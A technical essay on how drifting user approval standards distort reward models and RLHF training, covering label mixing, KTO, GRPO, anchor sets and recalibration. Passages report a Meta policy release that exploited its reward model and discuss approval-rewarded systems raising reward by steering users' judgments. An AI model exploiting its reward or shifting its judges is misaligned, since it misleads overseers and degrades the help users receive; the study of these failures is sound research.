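Meta's experiment gave each reward its own set of prompts and chose the best of four responses by that reward alone. This choice depends only on the order of the scores, so probabilities and log-odds would give the same result. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for hearts only where the helpfulness score is high. That would reduce the needless farewells, but it requires a cut-off for "high", so the helpfulness model's scores would need a stable level.

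Weighted sums have another weakness that involves the level. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that several slightly positive rewards can outweigh one critically low score, and that further gains in a reward still raise the sum when that reward is already more than satisfactory. Its remedy uses a minimum desirable value for a reward, which again depends on the reward's level.

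Wang and colleagues replace the sum of log-odds with a sum of log-probabilities. If judgments on the criteria are independent, the new sum equals the log-probability that a response is good on all of them. In their example, one response has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of log-odds are almost equal, but the first response is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both criteria. In their experiments, models trained with this transformation were better on helpfulness and harmlessness together at every penalty strength they tried.

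But the factor of 1.8 depends on the level. If the first criterion is user approval, the factor becomes 5.0 when the log-odds of approval fall by 2 and 1.04 when they rise by 2. When users are easy to please, nearly every response passes on approval, so the result depends mostly on the other criterion.

### Mixing labels from different periods

So far the reward model has at least ranked the answers correctly. It can also rank them incorrectly if the company trains it on labels from several periods without recording which period each label came from.

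The arithmetic is easiest if the judges' errors in the threshold model follow a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, because the log-odds of approval then equal the answer's quality minus the standard. Suppose the old answers had a quality of 0 and users judged them by a standard of −1, while the new answers have a quality of 1.5 and users judge them by a standard of 1.

| | Approval at the old standard, −1 | Approval at the new standard, 1 |
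|---|---|---|
| Old answers, quality 0 | 73% | 27% |
| New answers, quality 1.5 | 92% | 62% |

The new answers are better by either standard. But the company served old answers only in the first period and new ones only in the second, so its labels show only 73 per cent approval for the old answers and 62 per cent for the new. A classifier trained on all the labels scores the old answers 0.5 higher in log-odds, when they should score 1.5 lower. With β = 1 and both answers equally likely under the reference policy, a model trained on this reward would give the old answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent if the reward had the correct gap.

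The classifier estimates the gain in quality minus the rise in the standard, so it reverses the order whenever the standard has risen more than the quality. If quality and the standard have risen equally, as in the steady state of the treadmill model, both answers have the same approval rate and the classifier gives the improvement no reward. This is probably a more common danger than a full reversal, given the evidence that standards rise with quality.

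Subtracting a group average does not help, because the error differs between responses to the same prompt. The standard rose by the same amount for every answer, but the old answers have labels from the lenient period and the new ones have labels from the strict period.

The problem is smaller when both periods include some old and some new answers. Suppose each period supplies the same number of labels. If old answers make up 90 per cent of the first period and 10 per cent of the second, their approval rate across both periods is 68 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for new answers, and the order is still wrong. If the shares are 80 and 20 per cent, the rate is 64 per cent for old answers and 68 per cent for new ones, and the order is right.

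### KTO and the balance of thumbs

Some methods train a policy directly on thumbs ratings, with no separate reward model. The best known is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each response has an implied reward, r = ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The method maximises the average of

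- λ_D · S(β · (r − z_0)) for approved responses, and
- λ_U · S(β · (z_0 − r)) for disapproved ones.

Here S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), λ_D and λ_U are weights, and z_0 is the reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from π_ref.

This method contains a threshold much like Cursor's. Suppose users approve of a response with probability η. The curve S is equally steep at t and −t, so the average push on r is proportional to

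λ_D · η − λ_U · (1 − η).

Training makes the response more likely when η exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U) and less likely when η is below it. With equal weights, the threshold is 50 per cent.

Equal weights work badly when one label is much rarer than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the ratio of λ_D times the number of approvals to λ_U times the number of disapprovals is between 1 and 1.5. With one approval for every ten disapprovals and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. The documentation for Hugging Face's implementation, *KTO Trainer*, gives a narrower range of 1 to 4/3, and both weights are 1 by default. When the ratio is 1, the threshold equals the approval base rate, so training favours answers with above-average approval rates.

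The weights worked well under an artificial imbalance. The researchers discarded up to 90 per cent of the approved examples, raised λ_D to 13.33, and still got better results than direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons and used the full data. But they discarded examples at random, which creates a true prior shift, and that is easier to handle than a change caused by stricter users.

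The two answers have approval probabilities of 80 and 40 per cent, and weights of 1 and 1.5 put the threshold at the base rate of 60 per cent. If the log-odds of approval fall by 1 for both answers, the probabilities drop to 59.5 and 19.7 per cent. Both are then below the threshold, so KTO makes both answers less likely, and other responses that users may never have rated become more likely. Updating the weights moves the threshold to the new base rate of 39.6 per cent, and KTO again makes the better answer more likely.

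One experiment suggests how much an outdated balance could matter. On data with equal numbers of approved and disapproved responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues halved λ_D, the weight on approved responses, from 1 to 0.5. This gives the same weighted ratio as a fall in approval from 50 to 33 per cent with both weights left at 1. The score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 53.5 to 47.0 on school mathematics, but rose slightly on programming, from 30.9 to 32.2. Doubling λ_D also lowered the reasoning and mathematics scores. These results come from one model, and real drift would change which responses are approved as well as how many.

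The reference point, z_0, doesn't correct for drift. It depends on the two policies and not on the users' verdicts, so it stays the same if everyone becomes stricter overnight. It also doesn't affect the direction of the push, because it doesn't appear in the threshold. Responses whose implied reward is close to z_0 get the largest updates. The reference point is still useful for training, since removing it lowered scores by about 4 points on each of the reasoning and mathematics tests.

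### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the policy as an approval classifier. Its log-odds are the implied reward, β · ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), minus a shift δ. They prove that the classifier's cross-entropy loss is always higher than the direct preference optimisation loss, so reducing the cross-entropy loss lowers an upper bound on the direct preference optimisation loss.

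The method adds a shift and a weighting to an ordinary classifier. The shift, δ, is the midpoint between the average implied reward of approved examples and that of disapproved ones, and is updated with a moving average. The weighting accounts for differences in prompts between the two groups. If a model is good at writing and bad at coding, most approved examples will be about writing and most disapproved ones about coding. The method therefore weights each disapproved example by how common its prompt is among approved examples relative to disapproved ones.

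The loss averages approved and disapproved examples separately, so a change in their numbers does not upset the balance as it does in KTO with fixed weights. With exact prompt weights, the classifier's target for an item becomes

ln[η/(1 − η)] − ln[m/(1 − m)],

where m is the average approval of responses to that prompt. This resembles GRPO's subtraction of a group average. When users become stricter, both terms fall, and most of the change cancels. In the two-answer example, the log-odds of each answer fall by 1 but the targets fall by only 0.17, and the gap between them stays the same.

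The base rate can still affect training through the prompt weights. Jung and colleagues estimate these weights with a second classifier, which predicts from the prompt alone whether the label is an approval. Their derivation assumes that half of all labels are approvals. If 80 per cent are, and the company trains this second classifier on the unbalanced labels, every disapproved example gets four times its proper weight. Balancing the labels first would prevent this.

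In a test with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where a helpfulness score of 5 counted as a thumbs-up, a small model trained with the plain classifier beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2 per cent of the time. Adding the shift raised this to 13.8 per cent, adding the prompt weights instead raised it to 14.8, and using both raised it to 16.2. When approved and disapproved examples came mostly from different tasks, KTO and the version without prompt weights both made the model worse on the task that supplied most of the disapprovals, while the full method improved it.

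The prompt weights do not solve the problem of mixed periods. If old and new answers respond to the same prompts, they get the same weights, and the old answers keep the advantage of having been rated by lenient judges.

### When every answer passes

A high approval rate can also leave GRPO with nothing to learn. If each response gets a yes-or-no verdict and all the verdicts in a group agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) describes how optimisation then stalls despite high accuracy. With eight independent responses and approval probability p, the chance that all eight verdicts agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

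| Approval probability | Groups in which all eight verdicts agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 66.3% |
| 99% | 92.3% |

These figures are for prompts that all have the same approval probability. If prompts vary around the same average, even more groups have identical rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) suggests measuring the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, which shows the loss of signal directly.

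A stricter standard can restore the training signal. If the log-odds fall by 2, an approval probability of 95 per cent becomes 72 per cent, and the verdicts are unanimous in only 7 per cent of groups. So although GRPO cancels a constant added to a log-odds reward, the level still determines how many prompts contribute to training when the verdicts are yes-or-no.

Users rarely rate eight responses to the same prompt, so the verdicts would have to come from an automatic check or from a reward model with a cut-off. Using the reward model's scores directly would avoid exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation would magnify tiny differences. Eight scores spread over 0.01 would produce advantages as large as eight spread over 1.

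In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on mathematics problems with automatic checks. They trained only on problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores over eight tests for two sizes of the same model.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
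| GRPO with a reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong answers in each group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| GRPO with two imaginary zero rewards in each group | 29.2 | 32.9 |

In the last row, the imaginary zeros lower the group average, so every correct answer gets the same positive advantage. This restores a level but adds no information about which answers are better. Adding the zeros left the larger model worse than before training. The deliberately wrong answers gave the model something to compare with the correct ones, and they helped most at both model sizes.

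## Repairs that use fresh labels or fixed reference answers

A company can't detect a change in users' standards from unlabeled answers, so most repairs start by collecting new labels. The company can collect them for the model's current answers, for old answers it has saved, or for both. Two cheaper repairs only reweight the labels it already has.

### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a group of fixed items or models that people judge again in every period. If approval of the anchors falls, the judges have probably become stricter, and the company can allow for this when it interprets other approval rates.

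Chen and colleagues tested the idea on Chatbot Arena, where voters had become steadily more likely to reject both answers from unchanged models. They took the 18 fixed models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they followed three steps:

1. Estimate how the rate of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month, using only pairs of fixed models that did not include this one.
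2. Subtract those monthly changes from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
3. Measure the trend that remains.

Before the correction, the rate rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. Afterwards the average rise was 0.19 points a month, so the anchors removed 86 per cent of the drift. The rate still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one. Chance would produce about one significant change among 18 models, so a few probably had some drift of their own.

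The same pool of voters judged the anchors and the tested models, on the same website and in the same months. A company that used Arena's votes to correct the thumbs ratings in its own product would have to assume that Arena's voters and its own users change their standards together. Having the product's own users judge the anchors is safer.

Chen and colleagues subtracted percentage points, which is reasonable for models with similar rejection rates but can fail when the anchors are much weaker than the product. In the threshold model, a rise of 0.5 in the standard lowers approval from 50 to 31 per cent for an answer of quality 0, and from 98 to 93 per cent for one of quality 2. If the weaker answer is the anchor, adding its lost 19 points to the better answer's 93 per cent gives an impossible 112 per cent. The company should instead convert the anchor's 19-point fall in approval into a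 rise of 0.5 in the standard, then undo that rise, which gives the correct 98 per cent.

### Fixed answers as a stricter anchor

Arena used models as its anchors, and voters kept giving them new prompts, which may have become harder. Chen and colleagues point out that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter anchor because they also hold the task constant.

The difference matters for a reward model, which already takes the prompt into account. Suppose that harder questions lower a fixed model's approval from 60 to 50 per cent while standards stay the same. An accurate reward model already predicts lower approval for the harder items. If the company also subtracts the fixed model's 0.41 drop in log-odds from the reward model's predictions, the reward model predicts about 40 per cent when the true rate is 50.

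Fixed answers also have drawbacks. The person judging them did not write the prompt, and may be less forgiving, or less easily flattered, than the person who did. Some answers go out of date, so people may reject them because the facts have changed. An old answer can also become uninformative once nearly everyone rejects it. The anchor set should cover a range of quality. The company should introduce new anchors while people are still judging the old ones, so that it can link the two sets.

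If people approve of about half the anchors, measuring a change in the approval rate requires a modest number of verdicts. With 1,000 independent verdicts in each period, the standard error of the change is 2.2 percentage points, or 0.09 in log-odds.

Anchors can also repair a reward model that learned from labels of different periods. In the earlier example, lenient users judged the old answers and strict users judged the new ones, so the classifier ranked the worse answers higher. The company can add a constant for each period, c_t, to the classifier:

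log-odds of approval = s(z) + c_t.

Current users then rate some of the old answers. Approval of these falls from 73 to 27 per cent, a drop of 2 in log-odds, so the constant for the new period is 2 lower. New answers have 62 per cent approval, or log-odds of 0.5, which becomes 2.5 on the old scale. The old answers originally had log-odds of 1, so the new ones score 1.5 higher, which is the true gap. Without new-period ratings of old answers, the classifier could fit the data equally well with an unchanged standard and worse new answers.

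### Refitting the intercept

A cheaper repair keeps the reward model's scores and changes only its intercept, the constant term in its log-odds. The company collects labels on a random sample of current items and finds the constant c for which the average of

1/(1 + e^(−(s(z) + c)))

equals the observed approval rate. Unlike prior-shift correction, this takes account of which items the model now serves, so it leaves an accurate reward model alone when only the answers have improved.

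Refitting is exact when the log-odds of approval move by the same amount for every item. This condition fails in the threshold model with normally distributed errors, where a rise of 0.5 in the standard lowers the log-odds by 0.81 for an answer of quality 0, by 1.12 for quality 2 and by 1.31 for quality −2. A single constant would be only roughly right for all three.

The company can check the condition by fitting a slope as well:

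log-odds of approval = c + k · s(z).

A slope k near 1 supports using a simple shift. If k is well below 1, the old scores exaggerate the differences between answers. If k is well above 1, they understate them.

The slope can look fine even when the shift differs between uses. Suppose an assistant gets equal numbers of coding and chat requests, and users approve 70 per cent of responses to each. Users then become stricter about code only, and its approval falls to 34 per cent. A refitted intercept predicts 52 per cent for both uses, which is the correct average but 18 points too high for code and 18 points too low for chat. The company should therefore compare predictions with labels separately for each use, language and group of users, and fit separate intercepts where the two disagree.

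### How many labels an intercept needs

With n independent labels and an approval rate of p, the standard error of the rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

√((1 − p)/(n · p)).

For a rare signal, the relative error in the estimated approval rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of approvals. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 approvals, or 100,000 messages if users leave a heart on 0.1 per cent of them. The last column of the table gives the number needed to estimate the intercept with a standard error of 0.1, assuming that the reward model's predictions vary little.

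| Approval rate | Labels for a 10% relative error in the rate | Labels for an error of 0.1 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 10,100 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,100 |
| 60% | 67 | 420 |

Detecting a change in a rate takes many more labels than estimating the rate itself. If users give a heart to 0.1 per cent of messages, a company needs about 1.5 million messages in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 0.09 per cent.

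Each thumbs rating carries more information, but at Cider Chat's rate of 0.6 per cent of turns, collecting 420 ratings would take about 70,000 turns. Checking ten uses separately would take ten times as many ratings. The slope is also harder to estimate than the intercept. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope's standard error is twice the intercept's.

All these figures assume that the people who rate are representative.

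### Retraining in every round

Refitting an intercept can't help if the reward model ranks the new answers wrongly. The usual remedy is to collect labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the whole reward model before each round of policy training.

Meta did this for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues trained four successive reward models, each on all the annotators' comparisons available by its date, and tested every model on every batch. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model chose the same answer as the annotator; guessing would score 50 per cent. Annotators judged these answers at the end of recorded conversations.

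| Latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. It did even worse when annotators chatted with the characters themselves, scoring 60.8 per cent on its own batch and between 50.0 and 51.3 per cent on later ones.

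The ageing is more likely to come from a change in the conversations and answers, which is covariate shift, than from a gradual change in taste. The September model was no worse in December than in October. The December model was slightly better on the September batch than the September model had been, so learning the new preferences did not require forgetting the old ones. Nie and colleagues credit their consistent annotation guidelines for this. Since the data are comparisons, they contain no evidence about the acceptance standard.

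Noisy labels also lower these scores. In a separate experiment, a reward model agreed with one randomly chosen annotator 60 per cent of the time, but with three unanimous annotators 71 per cent of the time. Training on one opinion per comparison worked as well as training only on comparisons where the annotators were unanimous. A company can therefore save money by buying one opinion per comparison for training and several only for a smaller test set.

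Fresh prompts also matter for the policy. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts sent to the latest model and the other on prompts sent to earlier versions. In a live test, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6 per cent higher engagement depth (how much active users engage) and 1.6 per cent higher engagement breadth (how regularly users engage at all) than the other policy. This supports using recent conversations but does not isolate the value of recent labels, and users may engage more with a model without getting better answers.

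### Version 12

Regular retraining does not stop a policy from exploiting its reward model within a single round. Before releasing version 12 of the characters, Meta's researchers compared it with the previous version on user prompts. The reward model scored the new answers higher 70.7 per cent of the time, against 50 to 65 per cent for successful releases. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth hardly changed.

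The win rate on internal traffic, only 43.7 per cent, had been a warning sign. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now watch for a gap between the two win rates, and aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and no more than 65. Engagement rose again in the next three versions. But a single failure among eight public releases is weak evidence for the exact limit, which would probably differ for another product or reward model.

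The main difficulty with retraining is that it needs a steady supply of human judgments. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, reduce this need by reusing human critiques as fixed references. They train reward models to critique two answers before choosing one, and they reward critiques that make the same main points as a person's critique. Another AI model measures the similarity, so people don't have to judge each new critique.

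Most examples have no human critique, so an auxiliary model learns to predict their reward. Training changes the critiques, which would make a fixed auxiliary model inaccurate, so Wang and colleagues keep updating it on the examples with human references. The results were comparable to those from training with human critiques for every example. For approval, though, a fixed reference would preserve its writer's opinion, so this updating would miss a change in users' standards.

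### Weighting old labels to match a new policy

Importance weighting adapts the reward model to new answers without new labels, by giving more weight to old labels on answers that the new policy favours. For a comparison between answers a and a′, the weight is

[π_new(a|x)/π_old(a|x)] · [π_new(a′|x)/π_old(a′|x)].

With unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to match human judgment everywhere would not need the weights. A simpler model has to be inaccurate somewhere, and the weights make it more accurate on the answers the policy now gives.

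*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeats the correction over several rounds. After every 100,000 training samples, the researchers retrain the reward model with new weights and make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty. A larger reward model, instead of people, labels the data and judges the results. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this larger model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer.

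| Task and model | Standard training | Three rounds with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others come from one run each, so the small chatbot gains are uncertain. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final verdicts instead, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

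In a single-run comparison, moving the KL reference accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Standard training scored 59.6 per cent, standard training with a moving reference scored 67.5 per cent, and the full method scored 71.7 per cent.

It is unclear how much of the rest came from the weights, because the researchers made them nearly equal. They capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no comparison could gain more than 0.23 per cent in weight, and one that had become 10²⁴ times less likely would lose only about 5 per cent. This experiment did not include a reward model retrained without weights, so part of the gain may have come from retraining itself.

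Flattening is used because full weights can waste most of the data. Suppose that answer A made up 1 per cent of 10,000 labelled answers and now makes up half of the policy's output. Full weighting then gives each label for A a weight of 50, and the whole set is only as informative as about 400 equally weighted labels. If the new policy writes an answer that has no old labels, reweighting cannot help.

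### Giving recent labels more weight

When people's preferences change, old labels can be misleading even for answers that the model still gives. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation to this case. They multiply the loss for a comparison made at time t by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the current time and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps. The method needs a timestamp for every label and a choice of γ, which should be smaller when preferences change faster.

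To test the weighted method, the researchers simulated changing preferences over 100 steps and trained Llama 2 7B on the resulting data. In one test, the labels came from one reward model until step 51, 66 or 81, then from another. When the switch was late and the two reward models gave conflicting labels in most cases, the weighted method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary training. When preferences shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety, it was more than 10 points more accurate. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

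The weights explain why a late switch makes such a difference. If preferences change at step 81, only 20 per cent of the labels reflect the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95 those labels carry 65 per cent of the total weight. However, this weighting makes 100 steps of labels only as informative as about 39 equally weighted steps.

Many preferences between answers reversed in these simulations. But on Arena, preferences between models hardly changed while the acceptance standard rose, so discounting old comparisons would have discarded useful data for little benefit.

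Discounting labels from the lenient period also doesn't fully solve the problem of combining them with labels from a strict period. If the old answers have labels only from the lenient period, giving all those labels less weight leaves their average at 73 per cent, so a flexible classifier still ranks them above the new answers. Discounting works better when the periods overlap, with both old and new answers labelled in each. If old answers make up 90 per cent of the lenient period's labels and 10 per cent of the strict period's, counting each lenient-period label as a tenth of a label lowers the estimate for old answers from 68 to 49 per cent and the estimate for new answers from 65 to 63. The new answers now rank higher, but the gap in log-odds is 0.56 instead of the true 1.5. Estimating a constant for each period from the same overlap would recover the full gap.

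### Calibrating each rater

When the mix of raters changes, one repair is to estimate each rater's standard separately. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for ratings from 0 to 100 by giving every rater an offset and a slope:

rating = offset + slope · reward model's score.

Most people leave too few ratings for a reliable estimate, so the method moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

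τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose that offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and that single ratings scatter around them by 25. After five ratings, V is 625/5 = 125 and the weight is 100/225, or 44 per cent. Someone whose five ratings average 18 points below the prediction therefore gets an offset of −8.

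Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chat replies. The typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one offset and slope for everyone, and 23.3 points with his model, an improvement of 8.58 per cent. When he fitted the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, the improvement was 7.55 per cent. This means that much of the difference between raters persisted over time.

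Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46 per cent, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74 per cent. This suggests that people differ more in their general level than in how strongly they respond to quality, which is indirect evidence for refitting an intercept. But in a second set of ratings, for harmfulness, either adjustment alone made predictions worse, while both together reduced the error by 9.66 per cent, so the slope is also worth checking.

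The method needs at least five ratings per person. With about three, it did worse than one calibration shared by all raters. It also made predictions worse for 28 per cent of raters. People with unusual standards and few ratings are particularly at risk, because the method pulls their estimated standards towards the average. It did not change the share of comparisons that the reward model ranked correctly, because a positive slope and an offset preserve the order of the answers.

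Thumbs ratings would be harder for this method, which assumes continuous ratings. On a collection of ordered preference labels, the gain was 0.5 per cent instead of the expected 18 per cent. At Cider Chat's rating rate, an average user would need more than 800 turns to leave five ratings. A fixed offset also can't account for a rise in a person's standard, as happened with returning voters on Arena. The company would have to re-estimate each offset from recent ratings or combine it with a constant for each period.

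### Comparing two answers

When one person compares two answers to the same prompt, their acceptance standard largely cancels out, so a reward model trained on comparisons needs no correction when the log-odds of approval fall equally for every answer. For the same reason, comparisons don't show whether either answer is good enough. A company that had only the choices between answers on Arena would have missed the rise in rejections. Chen and colleagues suggest asking each time which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. This is more work for the rater, and the acceptability question still needs anchors if the company wants to compare its results over time.

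A company can also compare every new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The win rate then measures progress from a fixed starting point, even if users become stricter about both answers. As the model improves and wins more often, further progress takes more comparisons to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of winning, the company needs about 130 comparisons per model version if the win rate starts at 50 per cent, but about 4,700 if it starts at 99 per cent. It should replace the reference before the win rate gets that high, and compare the old and new references directly so that it can link new win rates to earlier ones.

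### Matching the repair to the drift

More than one kind of drift can occur at once, so it makes sense to check first who is rating, then use fixed reference answers to check whether the judges now rate differently, and only then adjust the reward model.

| What changed | How to recognise it | Repair | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers or prompts, with the same judges | Approval of fixed answers is steady | None if predictions match new labels; otherwise retrain, or reweight old labels | Labels on current answers, or the old policy's probabilities |
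| The standard, equally for all items | Log-odds of approval fall equally for all fixed answers | Refit the intercept; add period constants when combining old and new labels | About 420 labels at 60% approval, or 100,000 at 0.1% |
| The standard, for some uses only | Predictions are wrong within uses after refitting | Fit a constant for each use, or retrain | Enough labels for every use |
| Preferences between answers | People rank the same answers differently | Retrain and give recent labels more weight | Timestamps and a suitable discount |
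| The mix of people who rate | Individuals are steady but the groups' shares change | Weight groups to a fixed mix, or calibrate each rater | User histories, with at least five ratings each for individual calibration |
| Willingness to rate | The share of answers with ratings jumps, often after a redesign | Leave the reward alone and ask a random sample of users | A high response rate |
| Deliberate sampling by label | The company changed the sampling itself | Prior-shift correction | The approval rates before and after sampling |

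## Which standard a reward should keep

A company that corrects for drift has to choose which standard its reward should keep. Using an anchor set to undo a change in its users keeps the reward measuring approval by an earlier period's standard, while retraining on the latest labels updates it to the standard of current users. If the log-odds of approval have shifted equally for every answer, the choice matters only for decisions that depend on the reward's absolute level, such as whether to show a code suggestion or release a model. If users have changed their minds about particular answers, the two rewards train different models.

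### The case for each standard

Without a fixed standard, it is hard to tell whether a model has improved. A company that tracked Arena's verdicts on its own unchanged model would probably have wrongly concluded that the model had become worse. Conversely, a real decline can go unnoticed if users become more lenient. A fixed standard also gives training a stable target, so each round builds on the last and labels from different periods can count towards the same goal. If the standard dates from before the product's launch, it also has the advantage that the product did not influence it.

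The case for the current standard is that a product should serve the people who use it now. A programmer who once asked for single functions may now ask for whole programs, and an answer that used to save an hour may no longer help. Users can also be wrong to approve an answer, as when they accept code that later fails. A reward with a fixed standard would keep rewarding such answers. The fixed standard also depends on when the company began collecting ratings, which is an arbitrary date.

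Chen and colleagues write that "not all drift should be removed", since a measure of current satisfaction should reflect any real growth in users' needs. They advise evaluation platforms to report two measures, one with a fixed standard and one with the current standard. They are less definite about training. They say that combining labels from different periods may help by following what users now want, or hurt by adding noise to a fixed target, depending on the purpose of the label. But a policy trains on a single reward, so a company still has to choose one standard or decide how to weight the two.

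### Three users

Suppose an assistant gives some sound answers and some with a hidden error, and a user approves of 80 per cent of the sound ones and 75 per cent of the flawed ones. The table shows three ways this user could change. In the last two rows, the log-odds of approval fall or rise by 1 for sound and flawed answers alike.

| The user | Approval of sound answers | Approval of flawed answers |
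|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80% | 75% |
| Has learned to spot errors | 80% | 25% |
| Is used to good answers | 60% | 52% |
| Has come to expect less | 92% | 89% |

The current standard is better when a user has learned to spot errors. Earlier, the user rated the two kinds of answer nearly equally only because they missed the errors, so a reward that restored those ratings would do little to discourage mistakes.

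The user who has merely grown used to good answers still ranks answers as before. A fixed standard is right for checking whether the model has declined, because it would correctly show no decline. But the user's new verdicts may also be reasonable. If better answers are available elsewhere, a middling answer wastes time that it used to save. The user's current standard is therefore more useful for deciding whether to interrupt them with a suggestion.

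Arena's votes can't distinguish these two users, but Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to do so. If approval falls much further for the flawed answers than for sound ones, people are probably reading more closely.

The third user now expects less because the product has been poor. A reward that follows the current standard would show higher approval and count the product's failure as an improvement, so a fixed standard is better here. An anchor set would show that the user had become more lenient, but not why. To find out whether the product was responsible, the company could compare its users with similar people who had not used the product.

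Asking people to compare answers may not avoid the problem. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred, much as descriptions changed people's ratings in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. Lower expectations can also be appropriate. The paper argues that people should judge by the best the system could do after training, because a system trained to imitate a perfect agent may fail badly if it can't carry out that agent's plan.

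### Predictions that change the judges

The third user raises the wider problem that a system rewarded for approval can increase its reward by changing its judges instead of its answers. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

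Their simplest example, a biased coin, can be restated in terms of approval. Suppose users approve of good answers 70 per cent of the time and poor ones 30 per cent. The company then displays its predicted approval rate beside each answer, which sways users slightly. Actual approval rises by 0.2 points for every point the prediction is above 50 per cent, and falls by the same amount for every point below.

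A model that predicts 70 per cent approval for good answers raises their actual approval rate to 74 per cent. After retraining, it predicts 74 per cent, which raises the actual rate to 74.8. With further retraining, the prediction and the actual rate converge at 75 per cent. This point is performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data doesn't change it.

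The stable model does not have the lowest possible error. If the company predicted 83.3 per cent approval for good answers and 16.7 per cent for poor ones, actual approval would be 76.7 and 23.3 per cent. The predictions would be too extreme, but the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because users' verdicts would be easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this way of reducing error steering and distinguish it from learning, which fits predictions to users' current verdicts. In this example, retraining reduces error only through learning, whereas a model that took its own influence into account would also use steering.

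Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online method converges to stability if its average excess loss, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, shrinks to zero. Perdomo and colleagues' conditions generally fail for reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy, and therefore the answers that the next reward model learns from.

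A stable point may still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points arrive at the model with the highest error, when the error calculation includes each model's effect on its own data. An approval model could likewise be stable and perfectly calibrated because users had settled for poor answers.

### Tastes that follow the product

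Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes change too. In each round of their model, users choose among the system's outputs, the company trains the next version on those choices, and users' tastes then move towards that version's average output.

Suppose users like answers A and B equally, but the model's first version happens to give A 55 per cent of the time. Users choose from many outputs, and in each round their tastes move a fifth of the way towards what the model produces. If users are moderately selective, A's share grows to 65 per cent after five rounds and 97 per cent after ten. If the first version had favoured B by the same amount, B would have taken over instead. Either way, users end up sincerely preferring the answer that started with a small lead.

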